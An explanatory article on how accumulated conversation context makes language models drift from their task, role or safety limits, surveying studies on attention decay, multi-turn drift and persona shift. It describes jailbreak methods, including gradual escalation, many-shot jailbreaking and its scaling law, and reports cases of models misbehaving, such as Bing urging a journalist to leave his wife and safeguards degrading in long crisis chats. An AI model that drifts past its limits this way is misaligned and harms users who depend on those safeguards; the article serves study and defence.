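# How gradual shifts in context steer language models away from their task

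## What contextual derailment is

Contextual derailment occurs when a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, departs from its intended task, role or limits because of the text it has read so far, even though nothing in that text tells it to. This can happen by accident in a long, friendly conversation, or a user can cause it on purpose to get a reply the model would refuse to give if asked directly. Both result from how a chat model produces a reply.

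### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the text that is now one token longer. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such steps. As a formula, the model computes

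P(next token | all the tokens so far)

and contextual derailment is a matter of what stands to the right of the bar. The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, stay the same throughout a conversation. Only the text changes.

Small changes to the text can shift the probabilities considerably. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a study of how context distracts models, gives a harmless example. Given the opening "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had "love" and "football" as its top continuations. When a sentence about Russia and the Russian language came first, the model continued the same opening with "Spanish". The added sentence gives no instruction and states no fact about Argentina. It only makes the literal reading of "language" more likely than the figurative one.

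In a chat, the text to the right of the bar is the context, which is everything the model reads before writing its next reply. According to *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, the context includes the operator's instructions, every message, documents, tool results, and the model's own earlier output. Many recent Claude models accept up to a million tokens, which is enough for several novels.

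The model keeps nothing between one reply and the next. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, a program that talks to Claude normally sends the whole conversation again with each new message. The developer can even add replies to the history that Claude never wrote. So the model sees its past behaviour only as part of the text it is continuing. If one of its replies is a little looser than the instructions allow, it reads that reply before writing the next one, and nothing marks it as a mistake.

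The operator (whoever builds a product on the model) normally sets the task and role in a system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the context. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command", the ranking OpenAI wants its models to follow when instructions conflict. Some hard safety rules override anything a developer or user writes, while other rules are defaults they can change. But the model receives the system prompt as text, like everything else in the context, and the prompt's precedence has to come mostly from training.

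The same goes for safety limits. A base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, has no default personality. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes it as a supercharged autocomplete. Developers then compare pairs of replies and adjust the model to make the better one more probable. They also attack their own models and train on the attacks that succeed. The safety part of this training aims to make the model refuse harmful requests. A refusal is also a continuation, which training has made likely in certain kinds of context. OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover every context that occurs in real use, and almost no conversation of forty messages will have appeared in training.

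### The term and its neighbours

Contextual derailment occurs when the context causes a model to depart from its intended task, role or limits without any explicit instruction to do so. Implicit steering is the broader practice of using text to move a model's output in a chosen direction without stating the aim. The sentence about Russian was a mild case of implicit steering, but it did not derail the model, because nobody had given the model a task.

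Researchers have no single agreed term for contextual derailment. Another field already uses "conversation derailment"; *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) applies it to conversations between people that turn hostile. For language models, *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses "context drift" both for outputs that gradually diverge from the user's goal and for damage to the information the model works from. It also cites other researchers who prefer "task drift" and "instruction drift". *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses "persona drift" for a progressive divergence from the assigned role, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses "goal drift" for cases where an agent starts to pursue something other than its assigned objective. Priming means placing material early in the context so that it biases a later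 reply. Security researchers study multi-turn jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) defines the multi-turn kind as one in which the attacker spreads the harmful aim over several messages so that no single one exposes it.

These names conflate what gets displaced with whether anyone meant to displace it. In an example from Dongre and colleagues, a summariser slowly loses the tone its user asked for, which is part of its task. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot lost its role when, according to Understanding AI, it grew steadily more bizarre over a two-hour conversation and encouraged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. A multi-turn jailbreak displaces a safety limit.

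Any of the three can shift by accident or by design. In simulated conversations, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models moved furthest from their usual assistant character when the user was working through emotional troubles or discussing the nature of AI, without any jailbreak attempt. A model that resists one cause may not resist the other. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 shifted its stated beliefs a great deal under debate and deliberate persuasion, while Claude 4 Sonnet was more vulnerable than GPT-5 when the models only read and did research.

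Prompt injection and single-prompt jailbreaks fall outside the definition. In prompt injection, the context contains an instruction that conflicts with the model's task. For example, a web page that a model is summarising might tell it to recommend a product instead. Developers train against this, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the attacks' success rates were falling. Contextual derailment involves no such instruction to detect. In a single-prompt jailbreak, the attacker transforms a forbidden request, for instance by rewriting it in an unusual encoding, and the attempt succeeds or fails on that one message.

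Activation steering directly changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its next token, rather than the text of the conversation. *Context is All You Need* (2026) added a fixed shift to the activations of a Llama model. When the shift was large enough, the model stopped introducing itself as an AI and spoke as the Statue of Liberty. A user could perhaps get a similar persona through text alone by talking about New York harbour for long enough.

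### Judges and attack success rates

Much of the evidence on deliberate derailment is reported as an attack success rate, the share of cases in which a judge finds that the attack worked. The judge scores each pair of request and reply as 1 or 0. Because the judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with written criteria, the resulting percentages are less comparable than they look.

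*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack success rate usually measures the share of goals achieved at least once, not the share of attempts that succeed. If a harmful request has a 1% chance of succeeding on any one try and the attacker gets 392 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method had, in effect, the best of 392 replies to each request, while its rival had only one reply. Longer conversations raise the same problem because they give a model more chances to fail, whatever the messages say.

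The measured success rate also depends on the choice of judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same replies from two Llama models under one attack and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as one judge flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs, and some came from differences over what counts as a successful attack. For example, when asked for fake news, a model wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A judge that searches for refusal phrases scores that reply as a successful attack, but a human reader may well not. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

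### A tutor that ends up doing the homework

Suppose a mathematics tutor's system prompt instructs it to guide students with hints and never give a full solution to a homework problem. A student has this problem: "A rectangular garden is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. How wide is it?"

The student states the problem and asks where to start. At turn two, the tutor suggests calling the width w and asks how the student would write the length, which is good tutoring. The student correctly answers w + 3 and asks how the area comes into it. The tutor confirms the answer and writes w(w + 3) = 40. At turn five, the student admits to having forgotten how factoring works and asks to see it once with other numbers. The tutor solves x² + 2x − 24 = 0 in full, as many human teachers would. At turn seven, the student has found the numbers 8 and 5 but is unsure about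 the signs, and asks to see the line laid out like the example for comparison. At turn eight, the tutor completes the homework by writing w² + 3w − 40 = (w + 8)(w − 5) = 0, discarding the negative root, and giving the garden's dimensions as 5 metres by 8.

Each request was reasonable for a student to make, and none asked the tutor to break its rule. (When an attacker arranges small steps like these toward something the model would have refused at the start, researchers call it gradual escalation.) By turn seven, the context contains the equation and a complete worked solution in the tutor's own words, and the student is close to the answer. The rule is still there as one sentence at the top, but the obvious thing to write next is the finished line.

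A judge that looks for the final answer would place the tutor's failure at turn eight. The rubric in *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of tutoring models, also counts a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to derive, which puts the failure at turn four. Turn six may be the most serious, though it looks the most innocent. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) gave two small models much the same rule as this tutor's and had scripted students ask for a worked "practice" problem that was the homework with new numbers. The answer leaked in 58% of attempts with one model and in all of them with the other. Checks on each reply, or on the whole session, did not lower those figures at all, because the practice solution contained none of the homework's own numbers.

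Tutors do give way like this in tests, though the evidence is mostly about small models. In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated student draw answers piece by piece out of Qwen3-8B, an open model prompted to tutor. This worked in 61% of dialogues, on average around turn six. Asking for the answer outright worked in 68%, around turn eight, so small steps were quicker but not more effective. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* that GPT-5 withheld direct answers far more reliably than smaller models, though some of its hints gave too much away, which is roughly the fault at turn four.

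In those tests, the students were trying to get the answer. The student with the garden may really have been stuck. The transcript would read the same in both cases, so a judge who sees only the text often cannot tell whether the derailment was deliberate.

### Why models follow the context at all

A model that held rigidly to its first instructions would be safe from contextual derailment but of little use. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, use the philosophy of language to explain why. People in conversation keep a common ground, a stock of shared assumptions that each remark updates. "We should go there" is unclear until somebody has mentioned a place, such as a restaurant. The philosopher David Lewis compared this process to a scoreboard, which records what has happened and so determines which moves are allowed next.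 He also noticed that a remark that was out of order when the speaker made it can become acceptable because the others go along with it, which he called accommodation. People do this out of ordinary politeness, much as the tutor did from turn four onwards.

OpenAI sorts behaviour by how it may change. Tone and style are meant to be "implicitly steerable", so that a casual user gets casual replies without asking. Truthfulness and objectivity should change only on an explicit instruction; they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A workable test for derailment in general is therefore whether the context has changed something that only an instruction should change.

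The test is hard to apply because permission can change during a conversation for good reasons. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that the same worked solution can break the rules while the student is supposed to be finding the step, and be acceptable once the tutor has authority to show it. If the garden problem had been last week's homework, turn eight would have been fine. Whoever checks the tutor has to know what it was allowed to reveal at that moment, which can't be determined from the reply alone.

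## How a model drifts from its task when nobody is attacking

Models drift from their task by accident partly because the system prompt has less influence as the rest of the conversation grows, which is the usual explanation. But they also lose track of the task in conversations far too short for this to matter, often because of something they wrote themselves.

### A shrinking share of the context

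Suppose an operator writes 200 tokens of instructions. When the context holds 1,000 tokens, the instructions make up 20% of it, and at 20,000 tokens they make up 1%. If a model drew on all of its context equally, the instructions would then have a twentieth of the influence they had at 1,000 tokens.

Models don't draw on it equally, though. They combine information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. A model has many attention heads, and each head scores every earlier token for how relevant it is to the token the model is about to write. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

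weight of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score of j) over all tokens j

A token's weight therefore depends on its content, its position and the number of other tokens. In an invented example, every instruction token scores 3 points higher than every other token. Since exp(3) is about 20, each instruction token gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. The 200 instruction tokens then receive 83% of the attention in the short context and 17% in the long one, in both cases far more than their share of the text. Their share of the attention still falls as the context grows, because the weights must add up to 1 and each new token receives some of the total. That share would hold steady only if the gap in scores widened as the context grew.

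Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured both the drift and the attention. They had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user, and the other was tested. To check whether the tested bot still followed its prompt at a given round, they replaced that round's user message with a fixed question and had a short program score the answer. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

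Across 200 conversations with Llama-2-70B-chat, the scores fell within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 drifted too. More surprisingly, the tested bot gradually began to follow the other bot's system prompt, even though it had seen only the messages the other bot wrote under that prompt.

Li and colleagues then tracked how much attention one head in a smaller Llama 2 model gave to the system prompt. The prompt's share stayed almost flat while the bot was writing a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas under uniform attention it would have fallen smoothly with every new token. They explain this using a simplified version of the model, in which the tokens the model writes stay within the narrow region of its internal space that the system prompt occupies, while a user's tokens can fall outside that region and widen it. If this explanation is right, the user's text reduces attention to the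 prompt more than the conversation's length does.

The researchers hypothesize that this attention decay causes drift. To test this, they made the model attend more to its prompt by raising the prompt's share of attention to a power below 1 and shrinking the other shares to fit. With a power of 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The bot then followed its instructions better but scored somewhat lower on a test of general knowledge. This result supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because extra attention to the instructions might help even if something else had made the model neglect them. Both chatbots also date from 2023, so the size of the drift is out of date.

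### Lost within a few messages

Dilution explains little of what Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that models do well when given all the instructions in one message, and split the instructions into pieces. A simulated user, played by another language model, then revealed at most one piece per message. In one arithmetic problem, the first message asks only how long it will be before a boy is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

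The six tasks were solving arithmetic problems and writing Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, table captions and document summaries. Fifteen models attempted 600 instructions, ten times each. On average they scored 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it came in one. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest of the fifteen, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The models kept 95% of their original score when all the pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

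Most of the loss came from models becoming less reliable. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th). When the details came piecemeal, the good runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that failed would often have solved the same problem on another try.

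Models seem to go wrong mainly by answering too soon. If someone makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 melt every hour, it takes five hours to have 60, because the pile grows by only 12 an hour. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting can answer three hours. By the time the next message mentions it, the model's own confident solution is already part of the conversation. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first tried an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first tried in the last fifth. Models also tended to patch their old answers instead of starting again. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than the ones models wrote in one go.

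The comparison of early and late answers shows only a correlation, since some problems may be both harder and more likely to draw an early answer. In a cleaner test, the user repeats everything at the end. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the details came piecemeal, 76.6 when a final message restated all of them, and 90.9 when it got the same details in a fresh conversation. The model had the full instructions in the last two cases, so the 14-point gap between them most likely comes from the earlier conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) deleted the model's earlier replies and kept only the user's messages, and accuracy on the split-up arithmetic problems partly recovered.

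Drift doesn't require a long context. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable as soon as their instructions came in two pieces instead of one. Length matters less than whether a new detail changes the whole answer. When the two models translated a document a few sentences at a time, each message only added to the work already done, and they did about as well as when they had the whole document at once.

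The summary task also gives some evidence of which parts of a long conversation models use. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations in a summary were to documents from the latest message, and only 8% were to documents from the second or third. Documents from the first message were cited more than those from the middle, which is mildly reassuring for system prompts, since they come at the start.

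### Whether newer models still get lost

The fifteen models are all old now. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) repeated the experiment with nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. Laban and Neville also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication. The new test is also harder, because the simulated user holds back details, changes details it has already given, and switches to a related task, each twice in seven messages. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on arithmetic and from 86% to 80% on fixing real software bugs.

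In the version closest to the 2025 design, the user reveals details only late in the conversation. GPT-5.5's arithmetic score fell from 99% to 96% in this version, a small loss given that splitting the instructions into two pieces had been enough to hurt GPT-4o's performance. On questions that required searching through documents, GPT-5.5's score fell from 65% to 46%. With 50 to 200 problems per task, differences of a few points mean little, but a 19-point drop is hard to attribute to chance.

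Switching tasks hurt arithmetic more than late details did, and switching alone lowered GPT-5.5's score to 87.5%. Tack and colleagues also asked the older GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. A judge marked its answer correct 98% of the time after two late details, but only 82% after two switches. In the remaining cases, the model could no longer state its task.

Other work from 2026 also finds the effect, though its size varies. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models did at least 31% worse on arithmetic when they received the details piece by piece. Further training closed 75–100% of the gap, which suggests that the weakness comes more from how developers train models than from anything fixed in their design. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that systems that retrieve documents before answering also did worse when the conversation ran over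 several messages, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message accuracy. The effect looks worse in programming conversations, at least with older models. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models, including GPT-4o, through eight rounds of changes to the same code. In 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some previously correct behaviour, and later turns rarely restored it.

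### Whether drift keeps growing

If every turn added a little drift, a long enough conversation would ruin any model. Dongre and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* that this does not happen. Their measure compares the tested model with a reference model that stands in for behaviour consistent with the goal. At each turn t, both models read the same conversation and assign probabilities to the next token. The divergence between them is

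D(t) = sum over all tokens y of q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

where q is the tested model's probability and p is the reference's. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the tested model splits its probability evenly between two tokens while the reference gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. The reference in these experiments was GPT-4.1, with the user's original goal in its context.

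Dongre and colleagues then describe how the divergence changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − r(t)

Here g is the systematic change in the divergence at its current level, for example from imperfect memory, and r is the effect of any reminder at that turn. The important assumption is that g can be negative. If g becomes negative once the divergence is large, the divergence settles around the level where g is zero.

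As a made-up example, let g(D) = 4 − 0.5D and ignore the noise. Starting from 2, the divergence rises to 5, 6.5, 7.25 and 7.63, approaching 8, where g is zero. Suppose a reminder at the next turn takes off 3 points. The divergence drops to 4.81 but then climbs to 6.41 and 7.20, so a single reminder helps only temporarily. A reminder that took off 1 point at every turn would lower the level where the divergence settles from 8 to 6.

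To see whether real models behave like this, Dongre and colleagues tested two small open models and one larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, in two settings. In one, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a chattier style. Those pushes are explicit instructions, so this setting partly tests which instruction the model follows. In the other setting, which is closer to accidental drift, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and talked to a shop's or airline's assistant.

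In both settings the divergence fluctuated without climbing steadily. In the customer conversations it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9, depending on the model. Restating the goal at turns four and seven lowered those averages by 6–12%. With these reminders, a judge model's ratings of how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and character rose by 16–27%.

The evidence for a force that pulls models back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the change in divergence at each turn to its current level, and took the downward slope as a sign of such a force. But the slope would also be about −1 if divergence just varied randomly around a fixed average, because a high value would still tend to come before a lower one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the slope was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. For the smaller Llama with reminders, it was −2.4, which, taken literally,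 would mean swings that grow every turn. The fitted resting levels don't all support the benefit of reminders either. With reminders, the smaller Llama's fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but the larger one's rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

The experiments still show that divergence did not grow unchecked over a handful of turns. This is compatible with the decline that Li and colleagues saw, since a model can slip early and then level off. But the result is only limited reassurance, because a model can level off while following its instructions poorly, and some of the divergence is there from the first message simply because Llama and GPT-4.1 write differently.

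### Models that never quite held the role

Measuring drift from a role assumes that the model held the role to begin with. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption using single requests with no earlier conversation. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should handle and what it must refuse. They sent these assistants, running on 20 open models, thousands of exam questions unrelated to their jobs.

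On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of these questions. When another model had reworded the questions to look like part of the job, the failure rate rose to 71%. In English, Llama-3.3-70B refused 70% of the plain questions and only 4% of the disguised ones, while Qwen-3-235B refused 99% and 29%. One Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate requests.

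The disguise was deliberate, but ordinary users can disguise an off-task request without meaning to. A patient booking a scan may ask whether to stop taking a medicine beforehand, and the question sounds like part of the booking. A longer conversation gives users more chances to ask such a question, so some of what looks like drift may just be a boundary that was weak from the start.

Lei and colleagues also added text that pointed the model back to its system prompt, which improved Llama-3.3-70B's results by 41%. So reminders can help a great deal even without a long conversation to dilute the instructions. This is another reason not to treat the success of reminders as proof of attention decay.

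### What Microsoft and OpenAI have acknowledged

Two developers have described the problem in their own products. In February 2023, about a week after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that this happens because long chats can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes takes on the tone of the messages it is replying to. Laban and colleagues later measured similar confusion, and the borrowed tone resembles the way Li and colleagues' bots picked up each other's instructions.

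Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* soon announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. This was a blunt remedy, but it removed all the accumulated text, which a reminder does not do.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025, after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. It acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might respond to a first mention of suicidal intent by giving the number of a crisis line, as it should, yet much later in the same conversation give an answer that its safeguards forbid. OpenAI did not publish a failure rate or the conversation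 length at which the safeguards start to weaken.

OpenAI has since reported progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, but a rate of 95% cannot rise by half, so the May tests were presumably harder than the October ones.

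The May cases also seem to have tested a different skill. An earlier part of the conversation changed the meaning of a later request, so that an ordinary-looking question became a warning sign. A model that relied only on its system prompt would have failed these cases.

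## How accumulated context changes what the model expects to say next

OpenAI's May 2026 tests required models to read a question differently because of an earlier message. A model that does this treats the earlier text as evidence about what is going on, which is usually what users want. The same tendency may explain much of contextual derailment. On this view, a model continues a conversation as if it were inferring what kind of conversation it is and what kind of speaker is replying, and enough text of one kind can change that inference.

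The idea is plausible because developers train models to predict the next word of unfamiliar documents. This is much easier if the model can infer whether the document is a contract or a teenager's diary, and the only clues are in the text so far. The idea also fits what Li and colleagues saw when one chatbot picked up another's system prompt from the other bot's messages alone.

### How small pieces of evidence add up

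Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. With two competing hypotheses, it is simplest to write it in terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | hypothesis 1) / P(evidence | hypothesis 2)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is above 1 when the evidence is more likely under the first hypothesis and below 1 when it is more likely under the second.

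Suppose a model could read a conversation as either permissive, where the assistant goes along with whatever the user asks, or strict, where it keeps to its rules. To illustrate with invented numbers, say the odds that it is permissive start at 1 to 1,000, and every message is twice as likely in a permissive conversation as in a strict one. Each message then doubles the odds of the permissive reading.

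| Messages | Odds of the permissive reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 8 | 256 to 1,000 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 80% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97% |

Every message adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, so the first five messages raise it by 3 percentage points and the ninth to twelfth raise it by 60. Someone reading the transcript afterwards would probably blame the tenth or eleventh message, even though it was no stronger than the second. This is one reason gradual attacks such as Crescendo can seem to succeed suddenly.

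Evidence can also make the switch less likely. A reminder of the rules that halves the odds of switching would cancel the effect of one message. After ten messages, it would lower the probability from 51% to 34%, but after five it would lower it by only about 1.5 percentage points. So if the account is right, the same reminder should have very different visible effects depending on when it arrives, and one that seems to do nothing early on may still delay the switch.

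### A formula fitted to a real model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a more detailed version of this idea. Their formula gives the odds that a model will answer as a particular persona would:

ln(odds) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples of the persona in the context, b is the log-odds before any examples, and γ sets how much evidence each example carries. The exponent makes later examples count for less when α is above zero. The remaining term covers activation steering, which directly changes the model's internal numbers. In that term, m is the steering strength and a is how much difference the steering makes. In an ordinary conversation, m is zero.

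The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the illustration above, b is ln(1/1,000), or about −6.9; γ is ln 2, or about 0.69; and α is zero, so N* is about 10. If α were 0.5, N messages would double the odds only √N times, so the odds would become even after about 100 messages.

In their main experiments, Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a statement was something the model would say. The persona would answer "yes" to half of them and "no" to the other half, so the model could not succeed by learning to say yes. The researchers filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had already answered in character,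 then measured the probability that it would answer the next question in character too.

This probability stayed low at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. Steering towards the persona shifted the whole curve so that the switch came after fewer examples, and steering away from it had the opposite effect. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, and its predicted switching points correlated with the real ones at 0.97.

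Those correlations are very high, but the researchers tested the formula on held-out steering strengths after fitting it to the same persona at other strengths. The result is good evidence that examples and steering add together in the log-odds. It is weaker evidence that someone could fit the formula to a short conversation and predict what happens in a long one.

The experiments are also much simpler than a real conversation. Every example pointed towards the persona, whereas the student with the garden problem sent messages mostly consistent with ordinary tutoring. The formula covers only two alternatives, the persona and everything else, and it fits averages over many contexts better than individual contexts. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini.

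Bigelow and colleagues gave later examples less weight because earlier experiments had shown that models learn from examples at a slowing rate. If examples are independent, a textbook Bayesian reasoner gives the hundredth as much weight as the first. A reasoner who suspected that they all came from one source and partly repeated each other might reasonably discount the later ones, but Bigelow and colleagues did not derive the discount this way.

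### The scaling law from many-shot jailbreaking

One of those earlier experiments, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), tested an attack soon after models became able to read very long contexts. The attack placed a long invented dialogue, in which an assistant complied with one harmful request after another, before a final harmful request. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 never complied with the final request after 5 examples but did so consistently after 256. The models in the study date from around 2023, so these success rates are out of date.

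The more lasting result is the shape of the curve. On average, across the harmful replies that the researchers scored,

−ln P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−β) + K

where n is the number of examples and C, β and K are constants fitted to each model and task. This is a power law, with β setting how quickly the examples take effect. To see what it implies, take C = 8, β = 0.5 and K = 0, which are invented values. The probability of the harmful reply is then 0.03% after one example, 2% after four, 14% after 16 and 37% after 64.

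Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia questions and common-sense reasoning. This suggests that the attack relied on the model's ordinary ability to pick up a pattern from examples, which people use when they show a model two or three samples of the format they want. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models picked up patterns faster. It may therefore be hard to remove the weakness without making the model worse at ordinary tasks.

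Both of the standard safety training methods that the researchers examined made a harmful reply less likely when there were no examples, but they did not lower β, the speed at which added examples make such a reply more likely. In the invented case, if training doubled C from 8 to 16, an attacker would need four times as many examples for the same result. That is a real obstacle if the context fits only a few hundred examples, but a smaller one if it fits thousands.

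In Bayesian terms, training had lowered the prior odds without changing how much each example shifted them. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this interpretation by fitting a Bayesian curve to Llama-3.1-8B before and after its safety training. The safety-trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour but could learn that behaviour from the context as well as before. In the worked example, cutting the prior odds a thousandfold, to 1 in a million, would move the point of even odds from 10 messages to 20. If evidence accumulated with the square root of the number of messages, that point would move from about 100 messages to about 400. Because later examples add less evidence, safety training is considerably more useful than in the simplest version of the account, where every message counts equally.

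Enough training can do more than lower the prior. Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five sources, then trained them further on only one. A little further training mainly changed the probability the models assigned to each source. With more training, the models also began to lose their knowledge of the other four. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted.

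### Words that become likelier because they have appeared

Some of the context's influence doesn't depend on inference. A sentence about Russian made "Spanish" a more likely continuation of a sentence about Argentina, possibly because it suggested that the text was about languages. But *Llama See, Llama Do* also placed various texts before questions about simple facts, such as the capital of Canada, and found that tokens from those texts became more likely in the answer even when they were chosen at random. The study, which covered GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, named this effect contextual entrainment.

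Random tokens carry no information about what kind of speaker is replying. A defender of the Bayesian view could reply that words in real documents tend to recur, so a model trained on documents would learn to predict repeats. That may be how the tendency to repeat words arises, but it still differs from inferring a role because it favours the words themselves, whatever they imply. Meaning does affect its strength, since false statements about the fact in question had a significantly larger effect than other contexts.

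Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models. Including a sentence in the prompt made the models more likely to output it, even if it was false. In the garden problem, this would have worked against the tutor from turn four by making it more likely to repeat the symbols and phrasing it had already written, no matter how firmly the model still took itself to be a tutor.

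Entrainment grew weaker as models grew larger. Learning from many examples grew stronger with size in the Claude 2.0 family, which is some evidence that the two mechanisms are separate, although the studies used different models and tasks. Liu and Chu also traced entrainment to 2–4% of the models' attention heads and could turn those heads off without hurting performance, which suggests that the models don't rely on them to infer their task. It is less clear how specialised the heads are. The 2025 work had suggested that each type of fact had its own heads, but Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested 19 types of relation between words and found heads that mattered across several of them.

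### A formula for the tipping point

In October 2026, the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University published a formula in the journal *Patterns* to predict when a chatbot will switch from acceptable to undesirable answers. Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* described it as tracking an internal "compass needle". Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reported that the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases across seven models. Their May preprint, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), sets out the formula and its tests and reports the same result.

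The formula uses three vectors, or lists of numbers, taken from a late layer of the model. C is the model's average internal state over the conversation so far. B is the average for six desirable sample phrases, such as "The Earth is round", and D is the average for six undesirable ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The formula compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. This sum, called the dot product, is larger when the vectors point in similar directions, and also when they are longer.

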